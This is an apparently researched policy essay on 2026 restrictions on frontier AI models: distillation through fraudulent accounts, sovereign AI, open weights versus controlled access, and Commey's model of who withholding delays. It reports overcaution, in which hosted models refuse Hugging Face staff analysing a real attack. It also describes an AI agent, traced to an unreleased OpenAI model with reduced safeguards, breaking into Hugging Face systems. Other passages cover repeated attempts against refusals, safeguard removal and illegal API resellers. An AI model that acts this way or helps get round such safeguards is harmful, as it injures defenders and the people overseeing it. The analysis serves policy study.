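Sacks blamed Anthropic for the government's alarm. He said on a podcast that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", though Sacks admitted there was some truth in the claim. In his view, Anthropic persuaded officials that such models needed restricting by restricting one itself and telling everyone it was too dangerous to sell.

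The timing supports him up to a point, because the White House began planning its order soon after the Mythos announcement. But the two strongest interventions came as developers were widening access, when Anthropic had just put Fable 5 on general sale and OpenAI was about to do the same with GPT-5.6. If private restrictions had been the main provocation, officials would have had less reason to act then. They were worried about what the models could do. Even if Amodei had stayed at home, they would probably have found that out from their own tests within months.

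Some people suspect that the directive was meant to punish Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. This is plausible because the public evidence for the ban was weak and other models with the same abilities stayed on sale. But the government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later counts against this explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration.

The developers made government control much easier by keeping their models on their own computers. One letter to one company could shut down Fable 5 around the world, but the government could not have done that to K3, whose weights are on other people's machines. Anthropic and OpenAI had also shown how to limit a model to selected defenders, and Trump's order uses the same idea of trusted partners. Governments did seek the power to decide who may use a model, as the third step predicts. The Pentagon did so because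 of the limits Anthropic had set. In June, the government acted mainly because of the models' abilities, and hosted access let it act quickly.

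## What those shut out do

In June 2026 foreigners learned that the US government could cut them off from an American model overnight. According to the fourth step of the argument, those shut out will look for other ways to get a frontier model, and the search will turn into a contest. They can copy the model, build their own, switch to another supplier or bargain to get their access back. Outsiders did all four in 2026, but many had started before June, and some mainly wanted to save money.

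### Copying

Chinese developers were shut out of Claude well before June, because Anthropic does not serve China. They could still learn from it by distillation, which means sending a model a large number of questions, collecting the answers and training another model to give similar ones. This does not require the original model's weights. It saves money because the developer would otherwise have to pay experts to write good examples, or use computing power while its model finds good answers by trial and error. But the new model learns only from the answers its developer can collect, so skills that safeguards block are harder to copy.

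Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, at $25 per million tokens, all the answers together would have cost about $800,000. Developing a new frontier model costs billions, so even a partial copy would be worth attempting for that amount.

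In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

The published details are not all consistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Yet their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch AI dates to August and September 2025. DeepSeek released a later version of V3 that December, so the agencies may be right about the copying but wrong about the dates. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI had given away that model's weights under a permissive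 licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Outside researchers could check this if officials published the watermarks.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The two launches were 37 days apart, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days. Moonshot would have had less than three weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is possible, because developers often add this kind of data late in training, but the short time makes Fable 5 an unlikely source of most of K3's ability.

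K3's weakness at hacking is what one would expect from a partial copy. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Public versions of American models refuse much of this work, so a model trained on their answers has few good examples to learn from. Moonshot may also have had less computing power.

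American officials tend to call distillation theft when Chinese companies do it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, holds this view. Supporters of open models worry that treating distillation as theft would restrict developers who copied nobody. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objects to competitors doing it without permission. In an open-weights letter published in July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies asked policymakers not to treat distillation as misappropriation, and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted laws.

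Fortune (2026) presented the quarrel as a dispute over where theft ends and standard practice begins. Opening accounts under false names is fraud, whatever one thinks of distillation. It is harder to show that a developer owns its model's answers, and the complaint sounds weaker from companies that trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. The US government also worries about military use. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to develop AI for defence.

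Measures to prevent copying also affect honest customers. In October Anthropic limited how API customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, improved its detection of copying and banned tens of thousands of accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that these steps cut the amount of reasoning copiers could extract by 90% to 99%. Anthropic conceded that the steps had reduced its revenue and might disrupt legitimate work. The three security agencies recommended going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. A researcher flagged by mistake would have no way to tell that the answers had been altered, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

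### Building

A country with its own model can keep using it whatever Washington decides. Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for the goal of having AI that no foreign company or government can switch off. The shutdown strengthened the case for sovereign AI, but most of the projects to build it began earlier.

| Place | Under way before June 2026 | Announced around the time of the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
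| European Union | A plan from 2025 to put €20 billion into very large AI data centres | A "technological sovereignty" package covering open-source tools and computing infrastructure |
| Britain | A Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, from 2025 | A "fully sovereign frontier AI model", which BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others will design |
| Gulf states | Abu Dhabi's Falcon models, from 2023; the Saudi company HUMAIN, from 2025, and the Arabic model ALLaM | |
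| India | A national AI mission with about $1.25 billion over five years, from 2024; a 105-billion-parameter model from the company Sarvam | |
| Latin America | Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February 2026, with a budget of about $550,000 | |

RUSI describes the European and British announcements alongside the shutdown, but argues only that the shutdown will add to an existing push for sovereignty. The timing supports this. The European Commission had been planning the package's main law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, since 2025, and several large defence companies are unlikely to have put together a joint project within days of losing Fable 5. The shutdown may still affect how much money these plans receive.

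Most of the budgets are too small to produce a frontier model. The five-year budget of India's mission might not cover one new model, which Konwinski estimates would cost billions of dollars, and it also has to pay for data, skills and start-ups. Europe's €20 billion could make more difference, but it would buy data centres, and somebody would still have to train a competitive model in them.

When Falcon's largest version came out in September 2023, it was among the best open-weight models and performed somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By October 2026, the best open-weight model in the cybersecurity index of Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was China's GLM-5.3, which trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. Open-weight models from the Gulf, India or Latin America are presumably further behind.

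Many of these projects can succeed without matching frontier models. Latam-GPT and ALLaM exist largely to serve languages and regions that American developers neglect, and a modest model can do that well. Some projects adapt other developers' weights. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, while UlizaLlama, a Swahili model, starts from Meta's Llama. Mistral's decision to host GLM-5.4 suggests that even Europe's best-known developer cannot meet all its customers' needs with its own models. A country that holds a copy of the weights can keep using that version indefinitely, but it will fall behind if the foreign company stops releasing new ones.

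### Switching

A customer who loses access to one model can usually find another much sooner than a government can build one. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Fable 5 came back. Moonshot must have started work on a model of that size long before the shutdown, so the release was not a response to it.

K3 did well with programmers at first. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation company Arena's tests of building web pages and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's wider text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched 49 days earlier, and it cost 40% less. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that the release unsettled investors and led officials in Washington to raise the possibility of restricting Chinese AI. However, Arena's rankings record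 which answers people prefer, and K3 was much further behind in the hacking tests.

Other measurements put open-weight models several months behind. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI in October, is six to seven months, but it covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's latest figure for general ability is an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. In May the American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind.

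Researchers calculate such a lag by counting back from an open-weight model's release to the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a broad index in June. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 was already at 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the difference in ability is large, if closed models have just improved sharply. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap it found to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

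Most figures on how many people have switched are rough, because users of a downloaded model do not report to its maker. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track. In January Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said a quarter of all tokens came from open models, though this includes models from outside China. RUSI says that Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

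American companies can buy American models, but many choose Chinese ones, so their choices are good evidence of why people use Chinese models. The House investigation attributes these choices to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the typical leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% cheaper. A lower price per token does not always make the finished job cheaper, though. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, depending on which of seven benchmarks was run.

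Besides price, some companies may want a model that no supplier can withdraw. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to compare foreign and American use of Chinese models before and after 12 June. If lost access mattered, use should have risen faster abroad. Huang's figure comes from five months before the shutdown, so it cannot show whether lost access mattered, but a large move to open models had clearly begun by then.

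The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) warns in its title that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. It concludes that China gives weights away to make other countries depend on it, and that Chinese companies have begun to charge. Recent licence conditions from Moonshot and Z.ai give this some support. But neither company can take back weights that people have already downloaded, so those people depend on the company less than users of a hosted model do.

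### Bargaining

America's allies had a chance to bargain within days, at the G7 summit in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron met Dario Amodei there, and European leaders met jointly with Trump, Amodei and other AI executives. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the June directive, and the meeting produced little beyond general remarks about collaboration and regulation. The allies got Fable 5 back on 1 July along with everyone else, but RUSI records no promise that Washington would not cut them off again. Anthropic had given more European organisations access to Mythos on 2 June, before the shutdown, so that was not a concession either.

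China got more from Washington than the allies did. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The two countries had a fragile trade truce, and China had already used its rare earth minerals as leverage. The European leaders may have had leverage too, but RUSI's account gives no sign that they used it over Fable 5.

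### Washington's counter-move

Four days after Moonshot announced K3, Axios reported that officials were again considering how to keep American companies away from Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the options as limits on government purchases, official security warnings and the Entity List, any of which could discourage use without a general ban. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) points out that a ban on weights anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce. Anthropic opposed a ban, arguing that criminals would ignore it. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who took the reports as a sign that Americans feared losing a monopoly.

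Washington has so far focused on its own use of Chinese models. Zhou found that by mid-October it had neither put the leading Chinese developers on the Entity List nor broadly banned their models from the commercial market. Later that month the government barred federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek, and China protested, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The ban may also influence which models software companies and cloud providers choose, according to experts cited in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). Companies that sell software to the government have a reason to avoid a model it has banned.

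Congress may go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop the federal government from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would keep the Pentagon from using models linked to ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover any model that gained much of its ability through distillation from a banned one. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October a Senate committee had approved that draft and the full House had passed its own version of the bill.

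The US government has acted more forcefully on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in mid-November to stop companies from evading export controls by renting advanced American chips in other countries. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need more licences, which could slow those countries' AI projects. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the US government and American competitors.

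American companies are also trying to offer a better product. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released an open-weight model called Beam in October. The House investigation's first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

### Contest or competition?

In an access contest, people spend money to get round an exclusion or to enforce one, whereas in ordinary competition they spend it to compete over products and prices. One way to identify an access contest is to ask whether people would stop this spending if everyone could buy the best models on equal terms, with guaranteed continued access.

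By this test, most switching is ordinary competition. A business that chose K3 because it was cheaper would choose it anyway, Nvidia would still want an open-weight model that sells more chips, and Chile would still have reason to build a model for Latin America. But European governments would need much less infrastructure of their own if they could rely on American suppliers, so part of their spending on it is insurance against being shut out.

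Copying is only partly a response to being shut out. Chinese developers would still distil Claude if they could buy it freely, because distilling is cheaper than starting from scratch, but they would not need 24,000 fraudulent accounts to reach it. The chip rule is clearly part of a contest, since its whole purpose is to deny access.

The fourth step therefore holds for the United States and China, which both spend heavily on gaining or denying access. But their contest began with national rivalry and chip controls, years before Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, so developers' restrictions on access did not start it. For everyone else the evidence is weaker. Allies lost Fable 5 for 19 days and mostly continued with plans they already had, but that is little evidence of what they would do after a year without it.

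## The case for controlled access

The fifth step of the argument is that a contest over frontier models is worse than releasing them widely. In 2026 the contest led to fraud, duplicated spending and 19 days without Fable 5. Wide release would do a different kind of harm, because it would also give the models to people who want to break into hospitals or make a pathogen. Supporters of control expect that harm to be greater. They also want to be able to watch how people use a model, withdraw it if something goes wrong, and give defenders time to prepare.

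### Hacking without safeguards

In September OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, choosing recent ones that the model was less likely to have seen in training. During the test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

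The security company Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had announced ten weeks before Astra's launch, solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into the much better defended Zero Energy network. Constantin reported that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Because these tests ran without safeguards, they are a better guide to what people could do with published weights than with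 the hosted model.

### What attackers have done so far

Downloadable models have reached roughly the level that alarmed Anthropic in April. In an essay from early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had passed that level and that little had changed in the month after its release. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in risk.

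A run of serious disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reported that an OpenAI model had found one of them, a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. At the end of the month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive change in software maintenance he now expected.

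We cannot be sure from what followed GLM-5.3's release what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the members of Project Glasswing had spent months repairing software with a comparable model. If their work is part of the reason so little happened after the release, that outcome supports controlled access.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since seen more attacks. On 3 November it reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record speed, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining ready-made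 hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One such tool was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission.

The NCSC's account supports both sides. Open models are making attacks cheaper, but so are hosted models accessed through resellers who break the providers' rules. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. Prices may matter more than new skills. AISI estimated that a long attack on one of its test networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. The same number of tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model did not get as far.

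Attackers may gain more from AI than defenders for a while. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems could lose those systems.

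### Biology

Public evidence on biology is older and more limited. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own fields. Answering questions is much easier than growing a virus, which also takes materials, equipment and practice. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues described a broad consensus that future models would probably give motivated people of average expertise significant help, including with creating new pathogens. They accepted that nobody had yet seen catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

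Fixes also take much longer in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and that was exceptionally fast. A head start of a few months would help defenders much less against a pathogen than against a software flaw, so the case for keeping the ability away from attackers altogether is stronger.

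### What a host can still change

A company that hosts its model can improve the safeguards for every user at once. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI has flagged as high risk, according to the model's system card.

Refusals that work nine times in ten would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Monitoring therefore matters as much as refusal, because a provider that notices the third or fourth attempt can close the account. Someone running a downloaded model can keep trying unobserved, though they seldom need to. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues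 add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further.

A host can also withdraw a model, but nobody can recall published weights. A developer can therefore correct the mistake of withholding a harmless model by releasing it later, but cannot undo the mistake of publishing a dangerous one. Being able to withdraw a model matters most when nobody yet knows what it can do, which Astra's two unexpected discoveries suggest is common. It matters less once an equally capable model is free to download, because withdrawing the hosted one would then achieve little.

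### Whom does control delay?

Delay is useful only if it holds back attackers more than it holds back defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, a laboratory withholds an AI system that could do both good and harm, and two groups look for a substitute. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the weights, distil the model or buy access through a middleman. Defenders, such as volunteer programmers and small organisations, usually lack those routes and have to wait for something they can legally use.

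Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of success at every moment. The rate is λS a year for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of having a substitute by year *t* is

1 − exp(−λ*t*),

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. Releasing the model raises that chance to 1 straight away, so release adds exp(−λ*t*). The table uses the paper's baseline rates, which are illustrations and not measurements.

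| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | λS = 0.95 | λD = 0.70 |
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having one after a year of control | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| What release adds to that chance | 0.39 | 0.50 |

On these numbers release helps defenders more, because more of them would otherwise still be waiting. Commey also adds up each group's access over all future years, giving later years less weight through a discount rate ρ. Under control, the expected total is

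λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ)).

This total rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. With the paper's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access on average and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. With the same values of λ, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

The developer can raise λD by vetting defenders quickly and giving them a version that does what they need. This may lift λD above λS, in which case control favours defenders. Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is a step in this direction, although the safeguards on that tier still blocked most offensive tasks in its tests. Commey works through a case in which defenders are much faster than adversaries, with λD at 1.5 and λS at 0.2. Release would then add 3.7 times as much to adversaries' chances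 after a year as to defenders'. Dangerous biology may resemble this case if few terrorists can find a substitute and developers can identify most of the researchers who need the full model.

### Why release may still be worse

Even with the baseline rates, control delays sophisticated adversaries by about a year. If the harm they do is proportional to the time they have the model, and later harm is discounted at the same rate, control reduces their total discounted harm by about 27%. Whether that is worth the delay to defenders depends on how much harm the adversaries do and how much the defenders prevent.

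Casual misusers have almost no other route to a frontier model, so release raises their chance of having one from nearly 0 to 1. If the model is equally useful to all three groups, and a defender who has it prevents as much harm as a sophisticated adversary who has it causes, then after a year release has a net advantage of 0.50 − 0.39, or 0.11, before counting casual misusers. That advantage would disappear if casual misusers as a group did more than 11% as much harm as sophisticated adversaries, even without counting irreversible harm.

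The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In another of Commey's examples, it is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. Release adds 0.68 to adversaries' capability after a year and 0.61 to defenders', even though adversaries find substitutes four times as fast, which should favour release.

In a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, release becomes better than control once adversaries are fast enough. The dividing line is

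λS\* = ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ).

θ is the net advantage control would have if adversaries had no other route, divided by the harm they would do with a released model. If θ is one half, control is better when adversaries would take more than 2.9 years on average to get another route (a rate below 0.35 a year), and release is better when they would take less. If control avoids enough casual misuse and permanent harm to push θ to 1 or above, it is better however fast the adversaries are.

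Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version, where large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate damage. The scores count benefits, harm and a one-off penalty for losses that a developer cannot reverse. Higher scores are better, and the units are arbitrary.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of 2,048 combinations of inputs in which it scored best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
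| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Permanent controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Permanent control does poorly, but the shares are not probabilities and depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Control scored best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. Within the original ranges, its share was 2.5% where casual misuse was lowest and 38.2% where misuse was highest.

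The good results for open weights with safeguards also depend on the baseline assumption that default safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse, even though anyone can remove them. That figure looks generous. AISI's experience suggests a lower one, at least for current models, though its testers know more than a casual misuser.

Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder defenders, and Commey describes an example. In July an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its own unreleased research models, running with reduced safeguards, as mainly responsible. Keeping that model inside the company had not been enough to prevent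 harm, and the controls on other models had slowed the response. Commey suggests an emergency mode for vetted responders, or a private model that they can run themselves.

### How long a head start needs to be

A defender-first window helps only if defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

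μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. The rest of the formula lowers that chance to account for the window closing. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so that μ is 2. With λS at 0.95 and a window of half a year, the chance is about 0.52. The next table shows the chance for faster and slower defenders.

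| Average time to deploy protection | μ | Half-year window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (the paper's baseline) | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Faster repairs help more than a longer wait. For defenders who need a year, doubling the window raises the chance of finishing in time from 0.32 to 0.44, but halving the time they take raises it to 0.52. The slowest group would probably fail even if the developer never released the model, because adversaries would find a substitute first. A developer that wants defenders to finish within the window should therefore pay for repairs and installation as well as access. The formula gives the chance for one typical deployment, but if all defenders work at the same rate, it also gives the average share who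 finish in time, so at 0.52 almost half would still be exposed.

A security fix protects users only once it is running on their machines, and the period before that can be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 for each of six releases. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so finding flaws faster than users can install updates may temporarily create new risks.

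Recent windows have lasted around half a year, about the same as the lag Epoch AI measured for GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three new test networks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders in June, and Moonshot published the Kimi weights in November. If no adversary had anything comparable during those five months, defenders who need six months on average would have had a 57% chance of finishing, and those who need two years would have had a 19% chance.

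These releases also expose a weakness in Commey's model, which assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. When Moonshot publishes weights, both groups can download them on the same day. Adversaries then have an advantage only if they have other routes, such as theft, or can put the model to use sooner. Nobody has measured λS or λD, and Commey notes that a lag between release dates does not measure how long any particular group waits.

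### How a valuable model attracts effort

Commey also explains where the rates come from. A group would find a substitute at some rate λ₀ without trying, and each unit of effort *e* adds *k* to that rate. Effort costs *ce*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If a year of access is worth *v*, the best amount of effort satisfies

*c* × *e* = *v* × *k* ÷ (λ₀ + *k* × *e* + ρ)².

The left side is the cost of trying slightly harder, and the right side is what the group gains by doing so. A more valuable model raises the right side, so the group tries harder until the two are equal again. For a group with λ₀ = 0.2, *c* and *k* both equal to 1, and *v* = 1.27, the optimal effort gives a rate of 0.95, the same as in the baseline. If the value of access doubled, the group would increase its effort by just over a third, and its average wait would fall from 12.6 months to 9.8.

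This agrees with the simpler arithmetic behind the argument, in which control raises *v* for people who are shut out, but better security lowers *k* or raises *c*. Higher value has a fairly weak effect in this example, since doubling the prize shortens the wait by less than a quarter.

However, each group in the model chooses its effort without reacting to the other. A government does not spend more because its rival has, and the laboratory does not improve its security after an attempted theft. Commey leaves contests with such reactions to future work. His policy scores also omit what the groups spend on getting access. The nearest substitute is a one-off penalty on controlled access, for events such as a break-in at the developer or political capture, which he sets at zero in the baseline. Raising it across the range he tested cut the share of combinations in which permanent control scored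 best from 25.8% to 12.7%.

The model can therefore be used to compare ways of giving access, but not to determine whether a contest would be worse than wide release. A contest could move the rates in either direction. If rivalry between states raised λS from 0.95 to 2, the chance that a half-year window works for defenders who need six months would fall from 0.52 to 0.43. If developers responded by improving security enough to cut λS to 0.5, that chance would rise to 0.57.

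## The case for open weights and the objections

Commey's comparison depends mainly on who would misuse a model and who would defend against that misuse. Supporters of open weights also care about prices, competition and dependence on a few suppliers. In July 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations made these arguments in an open letter, which appears in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

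### What the signatories claim

Supporters of open weights argue that they widen access, because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one themselves. An organisation can use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for tasks that need them. Many already seem to do this. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites figures from Mozilla, where Krikorian is chief technology officer, that suggest open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the money. If so, closed models bring in about 12 times as much for the same amount of work. Part of the difference may come from users who run open models on their own machines and pay for chips and electricity instead of a service.

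The signatories also expect more competition. Several companies can host the same open model and undercut one another, and chip makers and application developers compete for the business too. But Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that running a large model still costs money. Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet K3 reportedly needs so many more of them that the savings disappear.

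Open weights also give customers more control. A company that holds the weights can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model and go on using it if the supplier changes its terms. Krikorian warns that the software around an open-weight model can still lock customers in, because it stores their history and controls what the model can access.

The signatories consider having only a few closed models dangerous in itself, because each is a single point of failure. Fable 5, for example, had recently been offline for 19 days. If researchers find a serious fault in a popular open model, however, its developer cannot repair every copy. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

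The most disputed argument for open weights is that they help defenders. Advocates say that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers will find more faults in a model than its maker would alone. They compare this with open-source software, which much of the internet relies on. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can find and correct a fault in a model's weights the way a programmer can fix a faulty line of code.

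The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

### Who signed and what they stand to gain

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral were among the first 25 signatories of the open letter. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 26 July the letter had 50 signatories, but Amazon had not yet signed, as IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) reported. Amazon, which is Anthropic's largest investor, had signed by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. A day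 later, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had passed 270, and Anthropic had still not signed.

Axios suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people train and run models. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced plans in March to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, partly to make its hardware the industry standard. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing power for other models and does not want to depend on one supplier. Meta's free Llama models make it harder for competitors to charge for closed ones. Venture capital firms signed too, and most of the start-ups they back could never afford to train a large model.

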